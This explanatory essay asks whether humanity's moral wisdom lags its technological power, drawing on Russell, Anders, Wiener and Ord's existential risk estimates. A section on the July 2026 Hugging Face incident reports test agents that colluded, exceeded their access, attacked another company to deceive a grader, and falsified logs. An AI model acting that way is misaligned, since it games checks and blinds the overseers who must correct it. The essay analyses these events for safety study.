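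The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied a year later with *Icarus, or The Future of Science* (1924). In Greek myth, Daedalus teaches his son Icarus to fly, and Icarus dies through his own rashness. Russell wrote that long experience of statesmen had made him doubt Haldane's forecast. He argued that science helps the powerful get what they want, which he thought was mostly bad, and that it had not made people kinder or more self-controlled. He compared people to domestic dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce appetite to survive. Human rivalry had likewise become dangerous now that industry could arm the rivals.

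Russell thought that people do more harm as members of groups than as selfish individuals. The French as a nation wanted a large population to defeat their enemies, but each family wanted few children so it could leave them more money, and he was glad that the families were winning. He also saw a problem with any plan to make people good through science. If physiologists discovered an injection that produced kindness, they could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them all on the same day. But unless the physiologists were already kind, they would sell the army an injection that produced ferocity instead.

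The following decades partly supported both Haldane and Russell. The League failed and a second world war came, as Haldane had feared. After that war, governments founded the United Nations, and France and Germany, which had fought three wars in seventy years, began to merge their coal and steel industries. This was roughly the lesson Haldane hoped people would learn. Russell could answer that they learned it only after tens of millions had died, and that the strongest states kept their armies and acquired atomic bombs.

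Ogburn's injured workers also fit both accounts. As Russell would have expected, the new machines served their owners for about fifty years. Then the injuries became intolerable and nearly every state changed its law within a decade, which is the response Haldane would have predicted. Haldane's process works when the victims or their allies have some power, people can see what is causing the harm, and enough of them survive to act, so it is little help against a disaster so large that nobody can learn from it.

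Another question is who decides what counts as moral adjustment. Haldane said that the future was hopeful only if mankind "can adjust its morality to its powers". One adjustment he imagined was a system in which most babies grow outside the womb and a small group considered superior supplies the parents of the next generation. He had an imaginary future essayist praise the results. Most people today would call this a moral disaster. Russell saw part of the problem at the time. He predicted that officials would choose the kind of people who suited them and would come to treat opposition as a sign of imbecility.

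### Is everyday decency in decline?

Researchers can now use surveys to test more directly whether people behave worse than they used to. In *The illusion of moral decline*, the psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) first collected 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said that morality was getting worse, and they said so about as often in the earliest surveys as in the latest. Surveys in 59 other countries gave much the same result.

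They then checked whether people's reports of current moral behaviour had worsened over time, as they should have if morality were declining. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with nearly 4.5 million respondents between 1965 and 2020. These included whether the respondent had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers, so Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline was an illusion.

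Their explanation is that people notice bad behaviour more than good, partly because the news is full of it, while their bad memories fade faster than their good ones. This makes the present look worse than the remembered past. If they are right, the illusion should disappear for times that people cannot remember. In one experiment, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were in different years, from 1 to 7. They gave people in 2021 an average of 4.27 and people in the year of their own birth 5.13. But they saw no decline before their birth, giving 5.14 for twenty years earlier and 5.05 for forty years earlier. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”* repeated this experiment and gave it full marks for replicability.

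In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a study's evidence that morality had stayed level. Most of the repeated survey questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, which is too short a period to test the complaint that morals were better in the past. One of the few older questions asks whether people trust others. The share who do fell from about 45 to 30 per cent in fifty years, yet the study counted the change as negligible.

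Alexander suspected that "variation explained" makes large changes look small, though he was unsure of the statistics. A calculation suggests that he was right. If each trusting answer counts as 1 and each distrustful answer as 0, and trust falls evenly from 45 to 30 per cent, the average is 0.375 and the variance of individual answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The yearly trend contributes 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. That is 0.8 per cent of the total, the same figure that Alexander found for this question. People's answers within any one year differ so much that even the loss of a third of a society's trust explains very little of the variance.

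Falling trust is not quite the same as falling morality, however. Trust reflects what people believe about strangers, and the illusion that Mastroianni and Gilbert describe could affect that belief too.

Alexander's other objection concerns what counts as morality. He found that the study measured actual behaviour without any questions about sex, religion, drugs or patriotism. Someone who grew up in 1940 and learned that goodness meant churchgoing and chastity would be correct to notice less of both. On this view, each generation sees a decline because it judges by the standards of its own childhood, which would also explain why people date the decline from about their birth. This explains well why people disagree about morals, but it has little bearing on the argument about technology, since neither churchgoing nor chastity is obviously needed to handle an atomic bomb or a frontier AI model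 safely.

The study is evidence against the view that morals are collapsing, but premise 2 can be true without a collapse. If everyday decency stayed level from 1965 to 2020, while more countries acquired nuclear weapons and computers became widespread, then at least one part of moral wisdom fell behind technology, as the premise describes.

### The case for moral progress

The psychologist Steven Pinker studied a much longer period in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and found great improvement. He reports that homicide rates in European countries fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Governments abolished slavery and stopped routinely using torture in their justice systems. Since 1945 the great powers have not fought one another directly on the scale of the world wars. Mastroianni and Gilbert also accept that slaughter, slavery and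 murder have declined over the last few centuries, though their surveys did not measure this.

Pinker gives several causes for the decline in violence. Stronger states punished private violence, trade made other people more useful alive than dead, and reading and travel helped people to imagine the lives of strangers. If he is right about reading, the printing press increased both its users' power and their moral wisdom, which Premise 2 tends to treat as separate. The press would also count against the view of the gardener in the *Zhuangzi*, who thought that clever devices damage the mind.

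The role of strong states makes the evidence harder to interpret. If fear of the police keeps a man from stabbing his neighbour, he lives under a better institution than his great-grandfather did, but he may be no wiser. Abolition is stronger evidence of moral change, because many campaigners against slavery had nothing to gain from ending it. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 while the trade was still profitable, which shows that a society can hold back from something it has the power to do. By then, however, British ships had carried enslaved Africans for more than two centuries.

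### Restraint in the worst case

A defender of premise 2 can accept all this progress and still argue that average decency is the wrong thing to measure. A society with atomic bombs or very capable AI needs restraint at the most dangerous moments from whoever happens to be in charge, and kindness elsewhere does not make up for one failure. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu go further and argue that a few malicious people may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

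Mastroianni and Gilbert cannot answer this reply with their surveys, because they deliberately left out moral extremes and asked about ordinary conduct. Russell's point about groups makes the difficulty worse. A man who lets strangers go ahead of him in a queue may also design weapons, and may do so out of loyalty to his country and his colleagues. A survey of his manners would not reveal the danger, which comes from the rivalry between his country and another.

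Laboratory games come slightly closer to what the defender is asking about, because they test whether people resist a temptation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite research by Yuan and colleagues, which found that players cooperated more often in 2017 than in 1956. But the stakes in these games were small compared with those of a war.

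The long peace between the great powers is the most relevant evidence, because the stakes are large and the people involved have real power. The peace may well reflect greater restraint, but very large wars are so rare that a quiet period proves little. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states since 1823 and estimated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could count statistically as a change in the long-term pattern.

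Ordinary decency still matters in the worst case, though, because leaders depend on other people to check their information, carry out their orders and sometimes refuse them. On most days, the inspectors General Bradley wanted for atomic energy would have needed only the kind of honesty that people are asked about in surveys. An inspector who took a bribe to overlook a hidden laboratory could have made the treaty worthless.

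## Making what one cannot imagine, understand or correct

Even an honest inspector is little use if he doesn't understand what he is inspecting. People may build something whose effects they cannot imagine, or rely on a system until nobody is left who can repair it. They may also lose the chance to correct a machine that is doing the wrong thing. Each problem needs its own remedy, because people who know how to repair a machine may still fail to imagine the harm it could do.

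### The philosopher and the airman

The German Jewish philosopher Günther Anders, who fled the Nazis in 1933, thought that people could now make things whose results they could not imagine, feel or take responsibility for. He called this the Promethean gap in a 1956 book, published in English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists the forms Anders gave the gap: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and machines and the human body. The gap differs from the lack in Protagoras' fable, where Prometheus gives people skill but not justice, because even a perfectly just person may be unable to imagine what a hydrogen bomb does.

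In the spring of 1959 Anders read a magazine report about Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026) recounts that Eatherly had flown the Straight Flush in support of the Enola Gay, the plane that bombed Hiroshima. His crew checked the weather over the city and signalled that the bomber could go ahead. The writer Robert Jungk, who wrote the introduction to the published letters, says that Eatherly later posted banknotes to Hiroshima, twice tried to kill himself, forged a small cheque, and held up cashiers without taking any money.

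The letters appeared in English in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962). In the first, Anders told Eatherly that he was "guiltlessly guilty". Eatherly, Anders wrote, had worked like a screw in a machine, on something whose effects he could not see or imagine, and could not have approved if he had imagined them. Eatherly's doctors treated his remorse as an illness, but Anders took it as a sign of moral health. Anders didn't try to console him, and said the remorse was bound to fall short because nobody can repent 200,000 deaths.

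Anders enclosed a set of commandments for the atomic age with a later letter. In them he estimated that people can at best repent the murder of one person and perhaps imagine the murder of ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand without difficulty. He concluded, "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." If he was right, conscience works worst where the stakes are highest, and making people kinder would not help much, because they feel kindness mainly towards victims they can picture.

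Some evidence suggests that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the dead of Hiroshima at 70,000. Anders's figure is nearly three times as high, but few readers will feel nearly three times as much when they read it. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. These were hypothetical payments for birds, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would treat a city.

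But people can hold back without feeling how much harm they might do. Legislators could read a total of workers' deaths, decide it was too high and vote for workers' compensation without grieving for each of the dead, who numbered 300,000 by Ogburn's estimate. Anders found a limit to what people can feel, but arithmetic has no such limit, and an institution can require someone to do it before anyone acts. Anders would probably have replied that officials also do arithmetic when they plan wars.

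His remedy was to widen the "moral fantasy", the ability to imagine what one is doing, and to have the courage to be afraid. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the attempt must fail. He seems to have thought that trying and failing to repent would keep people from taking part in such a deed again. That may be true of Eatherly, but it cannot prevent the first deed.

Anders contrasted Eatherly with two men who felt no such distress. The radar operator on the Enola Gay had said that for him "it was just a bigger bomb", and Truman had told an interviewer that he felt no pangs of conscience. Yet Truman had written in 1945 that machines were centuries ahead of morals. Apparently someone can believe the warning about mankind in general and not connect it with a decision of his own.

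Eatherly replied nine days after Anders's first letter with a slightly different diagnosis. He wanted people to re-examine their willingness to "surrender responsibility" for their thoughts and actions to a party, trade union, church or state. His complaint was more about obedience than imagination, because a man who has handed over his responsibility may be able to picture the victims well and still think that someone else is responsible for them.

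Eatherly is a doubtful example of failed imagination. Jungk writes that Eatherly helped to release the bomb without realising what part the air force had given him. If so, he lacked information that his superiors could have given him. The story of his remorse also comes largely from people who wanted it to be true. Jungk admits that two reporters from the same Waco newspaper left Eatherly's sanity hearing with opposite opinions, and the journalist William Bradford Huie argued in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) that the guilt-stricken airman was mostly a legend. Taratko notes on the blog of the Journal of the History of Ideas that Anders dismissed the psychiatric claims in his first letter, before he had heard from Eatherly.

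The idea of the gap holds despite these doubts, because it describes everyone who helped to make the bomb and was untroubled afterwards. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, objects more generally that blaming the human constitution leaves no particular group that profits from dangerous technology or could resist it. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a working-class one. He was right that a nuclear war would kill people of every class, but class does affect who decides to build the weapons.

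### Skills that machines replace

Plato's *Phaedrus* contains an early complaint about dependence on technology. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth, the inventor of writing, promises King Thamus that it will improve the Egyptians' memories and make them wiser. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and that because they will read a great deal without a teacher, they will seem to know much while knowing little. He adds that an inventor is not the best judge of the harm his invention will do, because he is as fond of it as a father is of his child.

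Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken memory, since few people today could recite a long epic. But writing let people keep far more than they forgot. His own complaint survives because Plato wrote it down. A cook who forgets a recipe can look it up. Losing a skill does serious harm only when its replacement can fail and too few people still have the skill.

E. M. Forster described a society in that position in his short story "The Machine Stops" (1909). Everyone lives underground in a separate room, where buttons bring food, music and a bed, and people talk to each other through glowing plates. The Machine that provides all this has run for so long that they have begun to pray to it. They tend it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Each worker has mastered part of the instructions, and nobody understands the whole.

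Repairs depend on the Mending Apparatus, which is part of the Machine. When gasping sounds spoil the music, listeners complain to a committee, which promises that the Mending Apparatus will deal with it. The sounds continue, and people get used to them, as they do to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. They are more upset when the beds stop appearing, and the committee has to admit that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. In the end the Machine stops and the people in its tunnels die.

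Most people already depend on things they cannot repair, such as boilers, but they can call someone who can. Forster's characters have no such person. When an AI system fails, the best people to call work for the company that made it, and as Pope Leo XIV noted, even they only partly understand it. A hospital or a tax office can still manage without AI if its staff remember how after a few years of using it.

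Some evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) compared the unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after.

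Before the change, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The true fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the system to highlight adenomas and looked less carefully without it.

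The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, although Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex. The doctors were also busier, and hurried doctors miss more. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. Lost skill cannot easily explain that, because they had the system to help them. Some of the fall may well be deskilling, but the study cannot show how much, or whether the doctors would recover with practice.

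If the effect is real, it is fairly easy to remedy. Airline pilots face a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often. A hospital could likewise reserve some examinations for unassisted work. This would help doctors keep a skill they already have. Doctors who train with AI from the first day may never acquire it, and a study of experienced doctors can't show whether they do.

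The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects dependence to change people more deeply. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he compares them to cows. Farmers bred docile animals that give enormous amounts of milk but are less agile, curious and resourceful than their wild ancestors, and he thinks companies are now producing tame humans, or "data-cows", who give enormous amounts of data. The comparison exaggerates how fixed the change is, because breeders altered cows over thousands of years, whereas a doctor who has grown careless can practise. But it includes a farmer who benefits from the cow's helplessness, while the Machine in Forster's story has no owner. A company that sells an AI assistant similarly has little reason to keep its customers able to work without one.

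### Wiener's runaway machine

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought people would still need to think when they had clever machines. In a late book quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us, because people would have to work harder to keep such machines under control. He had explained the difficulty of controlling them in a December 1959 lecture, published the following May as the article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

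He began by rejecting the popular reassurance that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It recorded past games and adjusted how much importance it gave each feature of the board, such as the number of pieces or their freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had written it. The programmer no longer fully controlled its play and could not have predicted all its tactics.

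Wiener's argument is roughly that a machine pursues the purpose people have given it, which may differ from what they want. It works faster than they can follow, so they don't understand what it is doing until later, perhaps much later. By the time they know they should stop it, the damage is done. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts such a machine must first be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

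Wiener illustrated the difference with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a wish-granting talisman to ask for £200. Soon an official from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The man gets exactly what he asked for, but his wish left out everything else he cared about. Wiener feared the same from a machine that had learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning left something out, the machine might meet their definition of victory in a way that destroyed the country.

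The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, which is what he wants at first, but he doesn't know the charm that stops it. He would have drowned while looking for it in his master's books. Someone who wishes carelessly needs to think harder about the wish, but the apprentice needed to learn how to stop the broom before he started it.

Wiener's most original point was that an off switch isn't enough. He compared human control of a machine to standing upright. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but he falls because he can't sense his body's position. In the same way, people may have the power to stop a machine but not use it because they don't know anything is wrong.

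Not all his examples fit. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. But bottles pile up slowly, and the owner could have seen them by walking into the warehouse. He lost control because he wasn't paying attention, not because the machine was too fast for him to react. Losing control this way may be more common, but it is much easier to prevent.

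### Two replies to Wiener

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program of the kind Wiener described, published a refutation in Science four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives its central passage. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and it has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones derived from those by rules the programmer has specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

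Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on its having one. The enchanted broom has no wishes either. The trouble comes from the lesser intentions that Samuel allowed for, because a programmer can write every rule and still not foresee what will follow. Samuel in effect proved this when he lost to his own program, even if everything it did came from what people had put into it.

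Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In later comments on Wiener's papers, he praised an earlier one as level-headed and regretted Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel knew the limits of the machines of the time better than almost anyone, and he was probably right about those machines.

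In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Steven Pinker responds to Wiener's book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), not the article. He admires the book but calls parts of it "tech prophecy", by which he means dark, Old Testament-style warnings that catastrophe will punish people for their decadence. Wiener also argued that an open society corrects itself by listening to its members, and Pinker thinks this argument answers the warnings. He argues that a society with free speech, good laws and a habit of learning from mistakes can control its machines, and points out that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peak.

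Pinker also disputes the monkey's paw scenario, in which an AI ruins the world by misunderstanding an order. For that to happen, he argues, people would have to be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine would have to be brilliant at everything except grasping what they meant. Pinker holds that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, so an intelligent machine would not misunderstand orders in this way.

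This confuses understanding an intention with acting on it. A swindler understands what his victim wants without trying to provide it. Pinker himself makes the distinction a few pages earlier, when he asks why an intelligent robot should want to enslave anybody and observes that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". That is a fair reply to people who expect every clever machine to crave power. But by the same reasoning, a clever machine need not want to do what its makers intended.

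Pinker's point about testing is stronger. Engineers don't normally connect an untried machine to everything at once, and Wiener wrote as if a learning machine would be given control of nuclear weapons straight from the laboratory. Pinker could fairly say in 2019 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Seven years later, OpenAI was testing its agents, as Pinker would have wanted, when some of them gained administrator access to part of the company's research network.

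### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

That happened in July 2026, during the same series of events as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

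Some tasks in the hacking test were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks seldom gave up. They looked for ways to pass without solving the problem, and soon found how to produce the required answers. But they expected the automatic marking program to check how they had got those answers. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the marking worked so that the agents could deceive it. The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

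This supports Wiener's claim about purposes rather well. OpenAI wanted to learn how good its agents were at hacking, but the agents pursued a passing mark, which was only an imitation of that purpose. The case also counts against Pinker's reply, because the agents were able to work out that nobody had asked them to attack another company and attacked one anyway.

The man with the monkey's paw in Wiener's story received the £200 he wished for, but the agents' effort did nothing for their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the marking program never made the check they were trying to evade. Some agents also dropped their own tasks to work for the group, or took instructions from other agents without much suspicion. Wiener advised people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, but this would not have been enough here, because the agents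 were partly following purposes they had picked up from one another.

His claim about speed is less well supported. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from about 11 to 13 July, which is slow compared with a car heading for a wall. Anyone reading the right messages could have followed it and had time to act. The difficulty was the amount of material, which led METR to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable". OpenAI now says that safeguards must operate at the speed of the agents, so it evidently doesn't expect people to keep up by reading.

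The incident supports his last step, that people stop the machine too late, in the way he illustrated with ataxia. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and a day later it found that they were the intruder.

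By then the attack had been over for a week. It had died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not establish why so many ended at once. OpenAI was able to shut down the tests and began doing so on 19 July, and it later paused some of its training. But while Hugging Face was under attack, OpenAI didn't know that anything needed to be shut down.

Samuel would have to argue that OpenAI put this behaviour in, and in a sense it did. The company found that complicated cheating had become more frequent while it was training one of the models, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. But nobody specified the behaviour "in advance", as Samuel said a programmer must. Modern developers reward results without specifying how the program should reach them, so they know much less than Samuel did about what they are putting in.

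Pinker has a better case, because the damage was limited, both companies published accounts of what went wrong, outside researchers examined the agents' records, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards. Factories and railways became safer in this way, but the process depends on accidents being small enough to learn from and on people noticing them. The accident also happened during a safety test, which is a little worrying because Pinker relies on tests to catch such problems before they do any harm. Anders would have objected to OpenAI calling it a test. He refused to call hydrogen bomb explosions "experiments" because he thought an experiment had to stay inside the laboratory.

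One incident cannot show how often agents behave like this. OpenAI was running these agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and had allowed some of them far more computing effort than customers get. METR's researchers spent six days at the company and looked mainly at a single week. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

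Its most troubling finding is that the agents looked for ways to falsify the logs of their actions, because they expected the marking program to read them. About 7 per cent of the logs that METR examined contained falsified passages, all of them minor. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because most of the record was accurate. If agents become better at falsifying logs, a company may have a working off switch and honest staff monitoring the agents, but the staff will see no reason to use it.

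## Technological adolescence and the odds of survival

OpenAI and Hugging Face both recovered from the accident of July 2026, but Premise 3, the step from unmatched power to ruin, concerns disasters from which nobody recovers. Their frequency is hard to estimate because people know of only one technological civilisation, and it still exists. Astronomers and philosophers have nevertheless been making estimates since 1961. Many of them borrow the American astronomer Carl Sagan's description of the present as a technological adolescence, a period in which a civilisation can destroy itself and has not yet learned to avoid doing so.

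### The lifetime of a civilisation

The first estimates came from people who wanted to know whether to listen for radio signals from other stars. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that might be sending such signals:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of planets in each system that could support life. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life begins, intelligence evolves and a technical civilisation arises. L is the number of years the civilisation keeps transmitting. One that transmits for ten times as long is ten times as likely to be transmitting when somebody listens, so N rises in proportion to L.

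Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astronomer, estimated L, the average lifetime of a technical civilisation, in the journal Science the same year. Time's *Science* reported his argument that planets suitable for life may be fairly common. He thought a technical civilisation would probably destroy itself soon after it became able to. His estimate of L was still about 6,500 years, because he expected the civilisations that didn't destroy themselves to last ten thousand years or more.

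In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, von Hoerner (1973) had no observations of how long civilisations last, so he assumed a lifetime of 100,000 years, which he admitted was "just a free guess". He estimated that the galaxy had about 2,000 million habitable planets and that intelligence could have appeared on them at any time in the past 5,000 million years. These figures gave 40,000 civilisations at present. A lifetime of 100 years would have given 40.

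Von Hoerner also showed how a small risk accumulates. He supposed that weapons become obsolete about every seven years and that each changeover has a 10 per cent chance of upsetting the balance of power and causing a war. The chance of getting through n changeovers in peace is then 0.9ⁿ, which drops below half after about six and a half changeovers, or 46 years. Those 46 years ended around 2018 without a war between the nuclear powers on the scale he feared. That hardly counts against his estimate, since he gave peace an even chance of lasting that long, but it doesn't confirm the 10 per cent figure either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar point about accumulating risk by comparing inventions to balls drawn from an urn.

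Another of von Hoerner's calculations has held up less well. He fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures and found that it reached infinity in 2026. He knew this was impossible and took it to mean that something drastic would stop the growth. He thought people would not limit their families enough unless governments made them. Some governments did use force, most notably China's, but in most countries birth rates fell because couples chose to have fewer children, as Bertrand Russell had noticed French families doing. The world now has a little over eight billion people, and the growth rate is less than half what it was when von Hoerner wrote. The long trend broke almost as soon as he had plotted it, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that the gap between power and wisdom must keep growing.

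In Scientific American's *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Sagan and Drake conceded that any estimate of the number of civilisations is "necessarily unreliable". Sagan was at least as interested in what a signal would teach, and argued that a single message from space would prove that a civilisation can live through its technological adolescence, because the sender would have done so. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he imagined planets on which science gives the inhabitants the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit their own actions and pass safely through a "time of perils", while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. He thus allowed that luck might save a foolish civilisation or doom a fairly sensible one.

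### One in six

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses Sagan's passage to introduce its account of the present. Ord dates the start of the time of perils to the first atomic explosion in July 1945, when humans became powerful enough that they might destroy their whole future. He is concerned with existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. This includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a dark age that ended after a thousand years.

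Ord thinks humanity lacks "the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes it could never undo, so his word "wisdom" covers institutions and understanding as well as morals. He believes there has been moral progress, but that it has been too slow. He credits reformers with winning recognition for the rights of women, children, foreigners and minorities, and notes that people have begun to include animals in their morality.

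His main example is the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping small depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew had lost radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun, and some were fainting from the heat and bad air. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines in the group, their consent would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 was carrying the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and persuaded the captain not to fire.

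Ord attributes the escape to luck, and it was luck that Arkhipov was on that submarine. But Arkhipov also showed restraint, and a rule gave him the power to refuse. A navy could have depended less on luck, without needing wiser captains, by requiring a third officer's consent on every submarine.

Ord also gave numerical estimates of the dangers. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reprints them, and most appear below.

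| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total risk. The 1 in 10 estimate covers only unaligned systems, so it leaves out most of the harm people could do with AI that obeys them.

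These estimates are judgements about events that have never happened, so there are no frequencies to count. Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He made them before ChatGPT existed. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not replace the 2020 table.

### What has to happen to the risk

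Ord's total covers one century. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 each century, the chance of surviving two centuries would be 5/6 × 5/6, or about 69 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. A lower risk in later centuries could raise these odds substantially.

| Risk per century, starting at 1 in 6 | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
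|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 16% | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% |
| Halves each century | 70% | 70% |
| Disappears after the first century | 83% | 83% |

Halving the risk each century gives humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely because 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 and so on never adds up to more than 1/3. A slower fall may not be enough. Suppose the risk is 1/6 in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. Humanity would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries, but the sum of these risks grows without limit, so catastrophe would eventually become practically certain.

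The hopeful part of Ord's argument therefore depends on the risk falling fast. The philosopher David Thorstad made this point in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect to survive another five centuries on average. If people removed the risk from this century alone, the average would rise to six. The extra century is worthwhile, but it falls far short of the millions of future generations that Ord hopes to protect. Surviving this century also gains people less if later centuries are more dangerous.

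People who believe that the risk is high now and that reducing it matters more than almost anything else must therefore also believe that the risk will soon become very small and stay small. Thorstad argues that this prediction needs evidence and that its supporters have offered little, though he doesn't claim to know that it is wrong.

Some reply that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. The medieval philosopher Gersonides gave much the same reason for the scattering at Babel. Settlement would help against an asteroid, but less against a hostile AI that could follow the settlers.

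Others expect advanced AI to end the danger by helping people detect and prevent every other threat. This could happen, but only if the systems are aligned and their owners use them well. People would first have to get past the largest risk on Ord's list, and the prospect of AI's help doesn't make that more likely.

Some economists expect societies to spend more on safety as they grow richer, as many have done to reduce pollution. But existential safety mainly benefits other countries and people not yet born, who cannot pay for it. Societies also cleaned up their rivers after seeing them polluted, but nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe.

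Another reply is that we don't need to be confident that the risk will disappear. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that it will do so after this century and leave ten thousand safe centuries. Removing this century's risk would then gain more than 160 centuries on average, not one. This is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that humanity is likely to outgrow the danger.

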